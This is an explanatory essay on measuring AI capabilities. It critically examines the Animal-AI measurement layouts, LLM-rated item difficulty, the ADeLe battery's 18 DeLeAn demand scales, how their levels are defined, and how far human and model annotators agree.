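Finally, a program infers the agent's abilities from its results. It starts by treating every ability level within the range as equally likely, then gives more weight to those that make the agent's successes and failures more probable. Suppose an agent misses a small, distant reward, and we think poor eyesight and poor navigation are equally likely explanations. The agent then reaches a large, distant reward. If an agent with poor eyesight would do this 80% of the time and a poor navigator only 10%, the odds are now 8 to 1 in favour of poor eyesight. Burden and colleagues call this *triangulation*. Their program does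 it for all 69 results at once and estimates each ability with a margin of uncertainty.

Two of the agents, Juohmaru and daydayup, succeeded on 54% and 52% of the tasks. Their estimated navigation abilities were 2.50 and 3.48, on a scale from 0 to 5.3. These estimates suggest that the agents had different strengths despite their similar scores, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because the uncertainties (one standard deviation) were 1.08 and 1.26. Estimating several abilities from only 69 results can produce large errors.

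The researchers also held back a fifth of the tasks and predicted the agents' results on them. They measured errors with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. For agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of the tasks, the layout predicted results better than the agent's average success rate did.

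### Thirty agents with known abilities

Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition entrants, so Burden and colleagues also ran a test with simulated agents whose abilities were known. One half of the group, Team A, simulated the results of 30 agents on 2,188 tasks, and the other half, Team B, had to infer the agents' abilities without being told how they behaved. Many of the tasks concerned *object permanence*, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Some hid a reward behind one of several barriers, and others in one of up to 12 holes. Control tasks checked whether an agent could cope with the ramps, platforms and pools of lava it might meet on the way.

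Team B's layout had seven abilities, including object permanence, memory and handling lava. The team described the agents correctly in about 75% of cases, and was especially accurate for agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness.

| How the agent behaves | What Team B inferred | Error of the layout's predictions | Error when predicting from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 95% of tasks without lava and 10% of those with it | Has object permanence, weak at lava | 0.067 | 0.250 |
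| Passes half of all tasks at random | Succeeds at random | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Goes to where it last saw the reward | Has object permanence | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| Handles hidden objects only in the barrier ("cup") tasks | Poor object permanence, weak at platforms | 0.012 | 0.250 |

The layout predicted results better than the average did for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. Most of those five nearly always succeeded, so the average already predicted their results very well.

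Team B didn't detect the agents that simply went to where they had last seen the reward. This rule fails only in some of the tasks based on experiments with chicks, in which the lights go out while the reward is moving. Only 36 chick tasks required object permanence, compared with 359 cup tasks, so the evidence against these agents carried little weight in the data.

The last agent in the table is more worrying, because the layout predicted its results almost perfectly but explained them wrongly. Team B had not included task type as a feature. Since the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, the layout could attribute the agent's trouble to platforms and still make the right predictions. Only testing the agent on a cup task with a platform would have revealed the error. Good predictions on new items of the same kind therefore don't show that a system has the abilities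 in its profile.

The estimates of ability were also better when the layout included the right features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 over all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. For ramps, the errors were 0.38 and 0.27. These estimates are not very accurate, since always answering 0.5 would never give an error above 0.5. Team B also had an advantage over most evaluators, because both teams knew the tasks and the general abilities involved.

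One objection to this approach is that ability estimates still depend on which items researchers use, even if they may no longer depend on which systems researchers test. Burden and colleagues expect that removing the easy items would ruin predictions based on the average but barely change those based on the layout. This is plausible if the layout contains the right features and enough items remain. But without the 36 chick tasks, agents that follow the last-seen rule would have been impossible to distinguish from agents with real object permanence. Similarly, the competition's best agents succeeded on 99% of the tasks and had estimated abilities near the maximum, so harder tasks might have revealed differences between them.

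The average is also an easy baseline to beat, since it ignores the items. A stronger baseline would be an *assessor*. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2022) defines this as a separate model trained on test results to predict how a given system will do on a given item. An assessor can use any pattern in the data and doesn't have to refer to abilities.

### From arenas to language

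Burden and colleagues regard the need for detailed knowledge of each domain and carefully designed tests as the biggest obstacle to using a measurement layout. Task features such as distance and reward size, for example, don't apply to a law exam. To compare systems across many benchmarks, researchers needed abilities that apply to every benchmark and a way to rate thousands of items with little effort.

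Researchers could draw on a list of 14 abilities that Songül Tolan and colleagues used in 2021 to connect the tasks people do at work with AI benchmarks. It includes memory, planning, navigation, quantitative and logical reasoning, and understanding other minds. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo presents a taxonomy of 14 abilities as a set of clusters, where a system might have one without another. He argues that human tests can't directly measure these abilities in AI, though parts of them may be reusable. A list of abilities only helps us say which ones an item needs, but to predict whether a system will succeed, we also need to know how much of each ability the item needs.

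In *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features* (2024), Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used a language model to assign these levels. They chose 11 features of text, including negation, uncertainty, vocabulary, reasoning and theory of mind (attributing mental states to others). They gave GPT-4 a definition of one feature, a scale and some examples, then asked it to rate a sentence. They averaged the ratings of an item's sentences to get the item's level. They collected over 933,000 ratings of about 25,000 items from 13 tasks.

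They defined an item's difficulty as the share of models that failed it. For each task, they trained a predictor on three-quarters of the items and tested it on the rest. They also trained one on traditional readability formulas, which use features such as word length and sentence length. The table gives the share of variance in difficulty that each predictor explained for some of the tasks. A negative number means the predictor did worse than predicting the average difficulty every time.

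| Task | Rated features | Readability formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic reasoning | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| Formal fallacies | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Legal support | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| MMLU, computer security | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| MMLU, college chemistry | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The rated features had a clear advantage on the first three tasks. An epistemic reasoning item might ask whether "Amelia believes it" follows from "Charles remembers that Amelia believes it". Replacing "remembers" with "suspects" would change the answer but leave the sentence about as readable, so unsurprisingly, readability formulas were useless here.

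The high figures for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, are harder to interpret. The readability formulas did slightly better than the rated features on three of the four subjects, although word and sentence length seem unlikely to explain most of the difficulty of a computer security question. Repeated questions may partly explain these results. MMLU's test set has about a hundred questions in each of these subjects, while Moros-Daval and colleagues count more than a thousand items per task. One of their features is the number of typos compared with the original text. The data therefore probably include several altered copies of each question, and a random split would put copies of the same question in both the training and test items. A predictor could then do well on a test question by matching its wording to a copy in the training items.

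The reasoning ratings were not especially useful even on the tasks that suited the rated features best. Vocabulary was the most important feature on those tasks, with an average rank of 1.75 out of 11, while reasoning had an average rank of 6.38. The failures on HellaSwag and one other task may have occurred simply because only six models had taken those tests, which made the measure of difficulty very coarse.

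The study took its features from the items alone but, unlike the earlier programme, based its difficulties on a particular population of models, so adding better models would change the difficulties. Because each task had its own predictor, the results don't show whether a given level of negation or reasoning makes items equally hard in different tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* also has a language model rate the items, but replaces the 11 text features with 18 general rubrics, called DeLeAn, and estimates a separate ability profile for each system.

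## How is a benchmark item placed on a demand scale?

A DeLeAn rubric gives instructions for rating how much of one ability or kind of knowledge an item requires. It describes the demand in general terms, then defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), each with three examples. An annotator, either a person or a language model, reads the rubric and the item and chooses a level. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses 18 of these scales, plus a percentage called unguessability.

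| Group | Scale | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | Finding or tracking a target among distractions |
| | Verbal comprehension | Understanding text or other meaningful material |
| | Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words |
| | Conceptualization, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts from examples and analogies |
| | Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps from what doesn't |
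| | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and steering one's own thinking |
| | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognizing the limits of one's knowledge |
| | Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want or feel |
| | Logical reasoning | Deducing conclusions from rules or premises |
| | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| | Spatio-physical reasoning | Picturing how objects are arranged and interact |
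| Knowledge | Five scales: applied sciences, everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities | Knowing the facts and concepts of the field |
| Extraneous | Atypicality | How unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere |
| | Volume | How long the item takes |
| | Unguessability | How often a random guess would be wrong |

The cognitive scales come from seven of the 14 abilities on Tolan's list. The researchers left out abilities that don't apply to text, such as visual processing, and split three of those they kept. For example, they separated comprehension from expression because some tasks require understanding something without putting anything into words. They added the knowledge scales because the general abilities could not account for success in scientific or humanistic subjects.

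### From a rubric to a rating

The logical reasoning rubric covers only deduction. Shortened, it looks like this:

| Level | What the item requires | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recall or simple matching, with no deduction | Name the capital of Austria. |
| 1 | One direct step from a clear premise | You must stop at a red light, and the light is red. What should you do? |
| 2 | A short chain, perhaps with "all" or "some" | Some books are fiction, and all fiction is interesting. Are some books interesting? |
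| 3 | Several linked statements, with simple negations | Everyone in a red shirt is over 30, and nobody over 30 likes ice cream. Can someone in a red shirt like it? |
| 4 | A long chain with complex conditions | Find a permissible order for recording seven albums, given five restrictions. |
| 5+ | An intricate, abstract chain, perhaps with nested conditions | Find the least number of pieces that 2,019 given diagonals can cut a 2,019-sided polygon into. |

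No fixed number of steps separates level 3 from level 4, so the annotator has to judge which examples an item most resembles. The same item can be at very different levels on different scales. The polygon problem appears again in the spatial rubric, as an example of level 1. Annotators are supposed to rate the minimum spatial reasoning needed to solve an item, and a person can solve this one mostly by deduction.

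GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rated every item on every scale. Each prompt contained the full rubric for one scale, one item, and an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. The 18 scales and 16,108 items produced 289,944 ratings. The researchers also rated a sample themselves, and GPT-4o mostly agreed with them.

The prompt contains nothing about which systems solved the item, as an explanation of difficulty requires.

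One of the items in the paper is a question about a 58-year-old man from MedCalcBench, a benchmark of medical calculations. GPT-4o gave it this demand profile:

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
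| 1 | Verbal expression, calibrating knowns and unknowns |
| 0 | Conceptualization, mind modelling, spatio-physical reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

Level 5 on the applied sciences scale, which includes medicine, means the item needs knowledge people usually acquire in graduate education. Level 2 for quantitative reasoning covers calculations such as taking 20% off the price of a shirt, so although the item is a calculation, the arithmetic is apparently not what makes it hard. The item is at level 1 for verbal expression because annotators consider only the simplest wording that would answer the question, however specialized the subject.

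The profile suggests that a system that fails this item is more likely to lack medical knowledge than arithmetic skill. We could test this by adding the necessary medical facts to the question. If the system still failed, the explanation would probably be wrong.

### Difficulty without extra thinking

The three extraneous dimensions concern features that make an item harder or easier without changing the thinking it requires.

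*Atypicality* is a guess at how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. "What is 2 + 2?" is at level 0, the sum of 21,251 and 2,835 at level 2, and the sum of two numbers with more than 15 digits at level 3. The researchers included this scale because a system may remember the answer to a familiar item instead of working it out. Under the rubric, no task found in standard tests or benchmarks can be at level 5, but GPT-4o gave level 5 to 60 ADeLe items, all of which come from benchmarks.

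*Volume* is the time a competent person would need to read and complete the item in ideal conditions. Level 1 runs from one second to one minute, level 2 up to 10 minutes, level 3 up to 100 minutes and level 4 up to 1,000 minutes. Suppose an item consists of ten simple additions and counts as correct only if every answer is right. If its errors are independent, a system that gets each addition right 98% of the time will pass only about 82% of such items, even though none of the additions needs more quantitative reasoning than the others.

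*Unguessability* is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options. For each item, GPT-4o counts the possible answers, including unstated ones such as the seven days of the week, or classifies the question as open. An open question that nobody could guess scores 100%.

These dimensions partly overlap with the cognitive ones. The attention rubric includes a question about the history of boxing, placed at level 2 when it has four options and at level 3 when it has eight options and a longer introduction. Adding options to an item can therefore raise its attention rating as well as its unguessability.

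### What a level means

The researchers wanted level 4 to mean the same amount of demand on every scale. They could have counted the steps in a logic problem, but there would be no way to compare those steps with years of chemistry. Instead, they defined levels by how many people we would have to sample to find someone who succeeds. An item's level is the lowest number *l* for which at least 95% of samples of 10^*l* people contain at least one person who answers correctly. (The paper has "highest" here, but it must mean "lowest", because a larger sample is always more likely to include a success.)

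If a share *p* of people can solve an item, the chance that a sample contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(sample size)

If 1% of people can solve an item, the chance that at least one person in a sample solves it is 63% for a sample of 100 and over 99.9% for a sample of 1,000, so the item is at level 3. The same calculation gives a range for each level.

| Level | People in the sample | Share of people who can solve the item |
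|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% to 0.03% |

The idea came from the knowledge scales, whose levels correspond to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. After looking at statistics on educational attainment, the researchers estimated that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) could answer a question at level *l*, for example one in 100 at level 3. They then used this estimate as a rule of thumb for the other scales.

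An advantage of this definition is that levels, unlike the difficulties in the study by Moros-Daval and colleagues, don't depend on which AI systems researchers have tested. A level 4 item stays at level 4 when a better system is released.

The drawback is that a level already includes a judgement of how hard people find the item. Burden and colleagues could measure the distance to a reward without knowing how many people or agents could reach it. But a level 4 in logical reasoning partly means that very few people could do the reasoning. If AI systems often fail at level 4, this may only show that items that are hard for people are also hard for AI, so critics can object that the explanation is circular.

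The definition also depends on which people we sample. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* contrasts the method with psychometric models in which demands depend on how difficult an item is for a fixed population. But a sample has to come from some population, and a question about local customs would have different levels in different countries.

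A more basic problem is that an item needs 18 levels, one for each demand, but people's success rate on it is a single number. If one person in 1,000 can answer the medical question, the definition puts the question as a whole at level 4. We can't work out from that rate that the question is at level 5 for medical knowledge and level 2 for arithmetic. To set each of these levels, an annotator has to imagine how many people would succeed if that demand were the only thing making the question difficult.

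The examples in the rubrics also don't always fit the definition. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker has to work out that Sally will look in the basket. Most five-year-olds can do this, so the test should be at level 0 or 1 by the definition, but the mind-modelling rubric lists it as an example of level 4. Mortgages and leases are at level 4 for everyday knowledge, which would mean that no more than 3 people in 1,000 know about them.

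GPT-4o rates items by how closely they match each scale's descriptions and examples, not by estimating success rates. Its ratings may still put the items on each scale in a sensible order. But there is little reason to think that a 4 for mind modelling is as rare an achievement as a 4 for formal sciences, where one of the examples is the fundamental theorem of calculus.

### Is level 6 twice level 3?

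The researchers describe their scales as *ratio scales*. Length is measured on a ratio scale, because zero means no length and one length can be twice another. Celsius temperature is measured only on an *interval scale*, because differences in temperature are meaningful but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The researchers want to be able to say that an item at level 6 makes twice the demand of an item at level 3.

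This is hard to reconcile with their definition, because the levels are roughly logarithms of how rare success is. By their rule of thumb, about one person in 100 succeeds at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 6, so success is a thousand times rarer at level 6.

The problem is clearest for volume, whose levels are based on logarithms of time. The base-10 logarithm of 10 minutes is 1 and that of 100 minutes is 2, which is twice as large. If we measure the same times in seconds, the logarithms are 2.78 and 3.78, and the second is 1.36 times the first. A ratio shouldn't depend on the unit. The difference between the logarithms is 1 in either unit, so logarithms of time form an interval scale.

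The researchers base their defence on the logistic curves they fit to a system's results. They argue that doubling an item's level can be understood as halving the *log odds* of success, which are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of success.

Doubling an item's level doesn't generally halve the log odds of success on a logistic curve. If a system has an ability of 4 and its curve has a slope of 1, its log odds are 4 minus the item's level. At level 3 the log odds are 1, a 73% chance of success. At level 6 they are −2, a 12% chance, whereas halving them would have given 0.5, a 62% chance. If each doubling of the level only halved the log odds, the system's chance of success would never fall to 50%, yet the researchers define ability as the level at which it does. On a logistic curve, each extra level lowers the log odds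 by the same amount, which again suggests an interval scale.

Psychometricians have long disputed whether test scores can support even that much. The supplement acknowledges the dispute and cites the psychometrician Frederic Lord, among others, for the view that a fitted model's scale is convenient but has no special meaning. For example, we could relabel levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 and adjust the curves to match. Every prediction would stay the same, but the old level 4 would now be four times the old level 2 instead of twice. On the other side, some researchers correctly point out that it is meaningful to call one student's odds of success twice another's, but this doesn't mean the first student has twice the ability.

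Relabelling the levels would change their averages and any statements about how far one system's ability exceeds another's. A predictor that only checks whether a rating is above or below some cut-off would still give the same answers.

### Where the 16,108 items came from

To assemble the ADeLe battery, the researchers searched the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences for papers with "bench" in the title and added benchmarks from other venues. They kept a benchmark only if it met several conditions:

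- Models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75% on it.
- Its questions were open or had at least four options.
- Each question had an objective answer that a language model could check.
- Its makers did not report using AI-generated content or having more than a few wrong answers in the answer key.
- It was publicly available by 26 December 2024, under a licence that allowed redistribution.

Nine papers qualified, with 20 benchmarks and 63 tasks between them.

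| Source | Items | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 5,431 | Exam questions in 14 subject areas |
| TimeBench | 3,102 | Reasoning about dates and events |
| AGIEval | 1,931 | University admission and civil service exams |
| ChemLLMBench | 1,723 | Molecules and chemical reactions |
| OmniMath | 1,664 | Olympiad-level mathematics |
| TruthQuest | 1,055 | Puzzles about truth-tellers and liars |
| MedCalcBench | 556 | Medical calculations |
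| SciBench | 355 | University science problems |
| LiveBench | 291 | Mathematics, reasoning, language and data analysis |

The researchers took up to 500 random items from each task, 21,996 in all, and then removed about a quarter of them in three steps. First, GPT-4o rated each item from 1 to 5 for the accuracy of its official answer, its objectivity and its clarity. The researchers dropped every item that scored 1 on any of these, which left 18,462. Next, they dropped items for which GPT-4o gave no usable demand rating, which left 18,291. Finally, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both graded GPT-4o's answers, and the researchers dropped items on which the two graders did not clearly agree. This left 16,108.

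The first step may have removed some good items. A human judge checked 50 of the items whose official answers GPT-4o had rated as surely wrong. The judge agreed in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and was uncertain in 62%. GPT-4o might reject a correct answer because it can't solve the problem, in which case the filter would tend to remove the hardest items.

Because of the 75% rule, the mix of items also reflects what AI systems could do in 2024, even if the demand levels don't. The same rule applied to today's systems would select different benchmarks.

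### Levels above 5

In principle the scales have no upper limit, but the rubrics stop at 5+ because the researchers found that people and language models have trouble distinguishing more levels with a single rubric. An olympiad problem and a far harder one may therefore both get a 5. The researchers expect to add items at levels such as 7 or 8 as AI systems improve. They argue that this would barely change the estimated abilities of older systems, because those systems would fail most of the new items.

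In May 2026 the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), still offered the first version of the rubrics and the battery, and invited other researchers to write rubrics for further levels and dimensions. The supplement mentions a version 2.0 of the battery, which could include more easy spatial items, which the first version lacks. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's authors, discusses possible future scales for *propensities*, or behavioural tendencies. Propensities would need a different kind of scale because both extremes can be bad.

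The Volume scale would be easy to extend, since level 5 could end at 10,000 minutes and level 6 at 100,000. The knowledge scales are harder to extend because they follow stages of education and already end with graduate study and beyond. Defining levels by samples of people also has a limit, because level 10 would require samples of 10 billion people, more than are alive, and a problem that no human can solve has no level.

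## Do raters agree on demand levels, and what does agreement show?

GPT-4o assigned all of ADeLe's demand levels, and the rubrics leave much to its judgement. If other careful raters using the same rubrics would often choose different levels, a demand profile would reflect GPT-4o more than the item. The researchers therefore compared GPT-4o's ratings with their own.

### Five authors and 900 items

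For each of the 18 scales, the researchers drew 50 items at random, making sure that every level had at least three. Five of the paper's authors rated the items, with three assigned to each. They first worked independently, then met to reach a consensus. If the three ratings of an item were two or more levels apart, the raters discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise they used the majority rating.

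*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports an average agreement of 0.83 among the human raters before the meeting, and 0.86 between the consensus and GPT-4o. The maximum is 1, and researchers generally regard anything above 0.7 as good. The preprint's text at one point calls the 0.86 a Spearman correlation, but its table and the *Nature* supplement both list it as an agreement index called r_WG. The two measures are quite different, since a rater who always chose one level too high would have a perfect Spearman correlation with the consensus but an r_WG of only 0.83.

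Raters agreed least about knowledge of the social sciences and humanities (0.70) and of applied sciences (0.73). At the meeting they found several reasons for their disagreements. Some raters who don't use English daily had misread terms, some items were beyond the raters' expertise, and raters from different cultures had different ideas of what counts as common knowledge. Nobody could explain a few of the ratings, which may have been caused by tiredness.

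These figures don't show that GPT-4o agrees with people better than people agree with each other. The consensus removes many individual errors, so a sensible rater will usually match it more closely than they match any one person. All five raters also belonged to the team that developed the rubrics and tested drafts on both people and language models. Outsiders with only the finished rubrics might agree less.

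### What an agreement of 0.86 means

The index compares the raters' disagreement about an item with the disagreement we would expect if they chose levels at random:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of uniformly random ratings)

For a scale with *A* levels, uniformly random ratings have a variance of (*A*² − 1)/12, a formula that *Context matters* uses for a related index. With six levels, this variance is 35/12, or 2.92. Ratings of 2, 3 and 3 have a variance of 0.33, which gives an r_WG of 0.89, while ratings of 2, 3 and 4 have a variance of 1, which gives an r_WG of 0.66.

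Two raters who differ by one level on an item still get an r_WG of 0.83. GPT-4o could therefore average 0.86 by matching the consensus on 18% of the items and missing by one level on the rest, or by matching on 80% and missing by two levels on 20%. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) reviews several alternatives to r_WG, including the average deviation, which would express the disagreement in levels.

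The index can also be high when raters can't tell the items apart. If two raters each toss a coin to choose between levels 2 and 3 for every item, they will match half the time and their average r_WG will be 0.91. If they choose at random among levels 2, 3 and 4, they will average 0.77, which still counts as good. These values are high because r_WG assumes random raters would use the whole scale. *Managers' Micro-Communities Matter* criticizes this assumption for ignoring rater bias. It also objects that the index depends on the number of points on the scale. If DeLeAn had eleven levels instead of six, a one-level disagreement would score 0.95 instead of 0.83.

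This happens with real ratings too. In *Developing measures to assess constructs from the Inner Setting domain*, clinic staff rated their workplaces on seven scales. A multi-item version of r_WG ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, which looks like good agreement within each clinic. But on six of the scales, differences between clinics accounted for only 10% to 22% of the variance, and on the seventh, ratings varied more within clinics than between them.

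That share of the variance is called an *intraclass correlation*. For demand ratings, it is the share that comes from differences between items, and it would be about 0 for the coin-tossers. Their *weighted kappa* would also be about 0. Weighted kappa compares the raters' disagreement with what we would expect if each rater kept their own mix of levels but assigned them to items at random. It counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

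If two raters both spread their ratings evenly over the six levels, a kappa based on squared differences equals r_WG, so an r_WG of 0.86 would mean a kappa of 0.86. If each rater's ratings had a variance of only 1, the same amount of disagreement would give a kappa of about 0.59.

ADeLe's sample is a much better test than the coin-tossing example because it includes items at every level, but it tests some scales better than others. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus was 0.94 for both natural sciences and verbal expression. In natural sciences, the consensus rating was level 0 for 26 of the 50 items and level 4 for 17, so a rater who guessed would often be four levels out. In verbal expression, 33 items had the same consensus rating, so a rater who chose that level every time would match all of those ratings without reading the items.

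### Changing the annotator

The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* repeats the comparison with two other annotators, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In another test, the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate them again. The table gives r_WG for eight of the scales and the average for all 18.

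| Scale | Among people | Consensus and GPT-4o | Consensus and DeepSeek | Consensus and Llama | GPT-4o before and after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal expression | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Mind modelling | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Applied sciences | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
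| Formal sciences | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Natural sciences | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Social sciences | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

(The supplement prints Llama's average as 0.74, but its 18 values average 0.77.)

Overall, DeepSeek's ratings are nearly as close to the consensus as GPT-4o's and predict success about as well. The choice of annotator matters more on particular scales. DeepSeek is considerably closer to the consensus than GPT-4o on applied sciences but considerably further from it on formal sciences. Llama does worse on most scales but is slightly closer than GPT-4o on logical reasoning.

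Shuffling the options doesn't change what a question requires, so a perfectly consistent annotator would score 1. GPT-4o scored close to 1 on most scales. On everyday knowledge, however, its ratings agreed less with each other (0.74) than they had with people's ratings (0.83), though the two figures come from different samples of items. Rewording the questions or adding irrelevant details might have changed the ratings more than shuffling did.

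Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human and AI raters labelled 90 items from abstracts in an astronomy pilot, and every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a person. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares ratings of comments for qualities such as insult and respect, and the models agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. More capable models tended to rate more severely, with a correlation of 0.52. If the same is true of demand ratings, which that study did not cover, replacing GPT-4o with a stronger annotator could shift the demand levels across the whole battery.

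Models don't always agree with each other, either. In *LearnOpt* (2026), two small models used identical instructions to classify 74 exam questions and gave the same answer for only 50 of them (kappa = 0.51).

### Where GPT-4o and people differed

GPT-4o is also one of the 15 models that the researchers tested on ADeLe. If it gives high ratings to items it can't do, its demand levels will partly reflect its own failures. To check this, the researchers measured the correlation between its disagreements with the consensus and its failures on the same items. The average correlation over the 18 scales was −0.06, and they concluded that there was little or no association.

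But the correlations behind this average range from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences. With 50 items, a correlation beyond about ±0.28 would occur by chance roughly one time in 20, or on about one of the 18 scales. Five scales had correlations that large, but some were positive and some negative, so they largely cancelled out in the average. GPT-4o's failures may therefore be related to its ratings on some scales, though not in a consistent direction.

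The supplement also lists six items that GPT-4o rated higher than the consensus did. One asks for the results of fertilization. The consensus put it at level 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, while GPT-4o put it at level 4. People may have classified the question as pure biology, a natural science, while GPT-4o may have classified it as medicine. Another item asks how much the enthalpy of sulfur dioxide rises when the gas is heated. The consensus put it at level 2 and GPT-4o put it at level 4.

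GPT-4o answered three of the six items correctly. The researchers take these three as evidence that it annotates well, because it "annotates them as easier, and succeeds at them". But in the levels they list, GPT-4o rated all three as harder than people did.

They found no examples in which GPT-4o rated an item two or more levels below the consensus, but their search method may explain this. They checked each item only on the scale where its level was highest. People rated each item on just one scale, so GPT-4o's ratings must have determined which scale was highest, and the search would have missed most of the items it rated too low. The full results do contain some examples. For everyday knowledge, the consensus put 13 items at the same level, but GPT-4o's ratings of them ranged from 0 to 5.

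### Can an annotator rate an item it can't solve?

GPT-4o failed about 29% of the ADeLe items but rated the demands of all of them. A model can plausibly rate items it can't solve, since many people can recognize an olympiad problem without being able to solve it, and the examples in the rubrics make this easier. But the annotator is supposed to judge the minimum an item requires, and someone who doesn't know the solution can't easily tell whether a hard-looking problem has a short one.

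Being able to solve an item doesn't guarantee a good rating either. Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, tested eight models on items from English exams for Chinese students. Each item has a passage and a statement, and the test-taker decides whether the statement is true. The models had to classify the items by two features:

- *Evidence Scope* is whether the reader needs one sentence of the passage or several, or whether the passage doesn't contain enough information.
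- *Transformation Level* is how far the statement departs from the wording of the passage. The simpler version has three levels, for matching words, paraphrase and inference. A five-level version also records whether the phrases are in a different order.

Three experts labelled the items, and the study kept only those on which at least two agreed. The scores below are macro F1 (maximum 100), which combines precision and recall and gives each category equal weight.

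| Task | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Scope | 74.8 | 87.0 |
| Transformation Level, three levels | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Transformation Level, five levels | 61.3 | 83.0 |

The experts' scores are somewhat inflated because the correct labels came from their own judgements. Even so, the models did much worse than the experts on two of the three tasks, although most of the models answered the items well.

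In one passage, a character says she is so sad she needs to be by herself, and only the previous sentence identifies her as Sadness. GPT-4o used both sentences to work out that Sadness wanted to be alone, but then classified the item as needing only the later one. Hwang and colleagues describe this as a failure of metacognition, because the model didn't recognize what it had just done. A more modest explanation is that the model drew the line between the categories in a different place from the experts, whose rules for when a pronoun makes an earlier sentence necessary are partly a matter of convention.

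Turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode lowered its score from 65.4 to 62.6 on Evidence Scope and from 78.2 to 69.4 on the three-level task.

*KLEAR* (2026) has a language model rate Korean exam questions on two demands, the knowledge a question needs and how the test-taker must apply it. Giving the model a worked line of reasoning improved its agreement with people on application, where kappa reached 0.69, but not on knowledge. This may be because a solution shows which facts were used but not how advanced they are. The model put 21 of 60 questions at one of the intermediate knowledge levels, while the two human raters put 14 and 5 there.

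Ratings may also be least reliable for the hardest items. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), the models disagreed with human markers most at the two highest of four cognitive levels, though both were marking students' answers rather than rating questions.

### One impression or eighteen?

An annotator who finds an item daunting may give it high ratings on every scale, regardless of what it requires. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*. The researchers gave GPT-4o only one rubric at a time, so it couldn't copy a rating from one scale to the next. But it read the same item each time and could have formed the same general impression.

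Two of the correlations between scales are above 0.8. Both involve conceptualization, learning and abstraction, which is closely related to logical reasoning and to the three scales for metacognition and critical thinking. The researchers argue that two scales are redundant only if nobody could write an item that is high on one and low on the other, and such items can still exist when the correlation is 0.8. They also point out that the correlations depend on the choice of benchmarks. An olympiad problem probably requires both abstraction and logical reasoning, so a battery with many olympiad problems would produce a high correlation even if the ratings were perfect.

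A halo over all 18 scales is unlikely, because it would make all the correlations between them positive. But everyday knowledge and social science knowledge correlate negatively with several other scales, including those for reasoning. The 18 scales also predict success better than a single rating of overall difficulty. A narrower halo over abstraction, reasoning and critical thinking remains possible.

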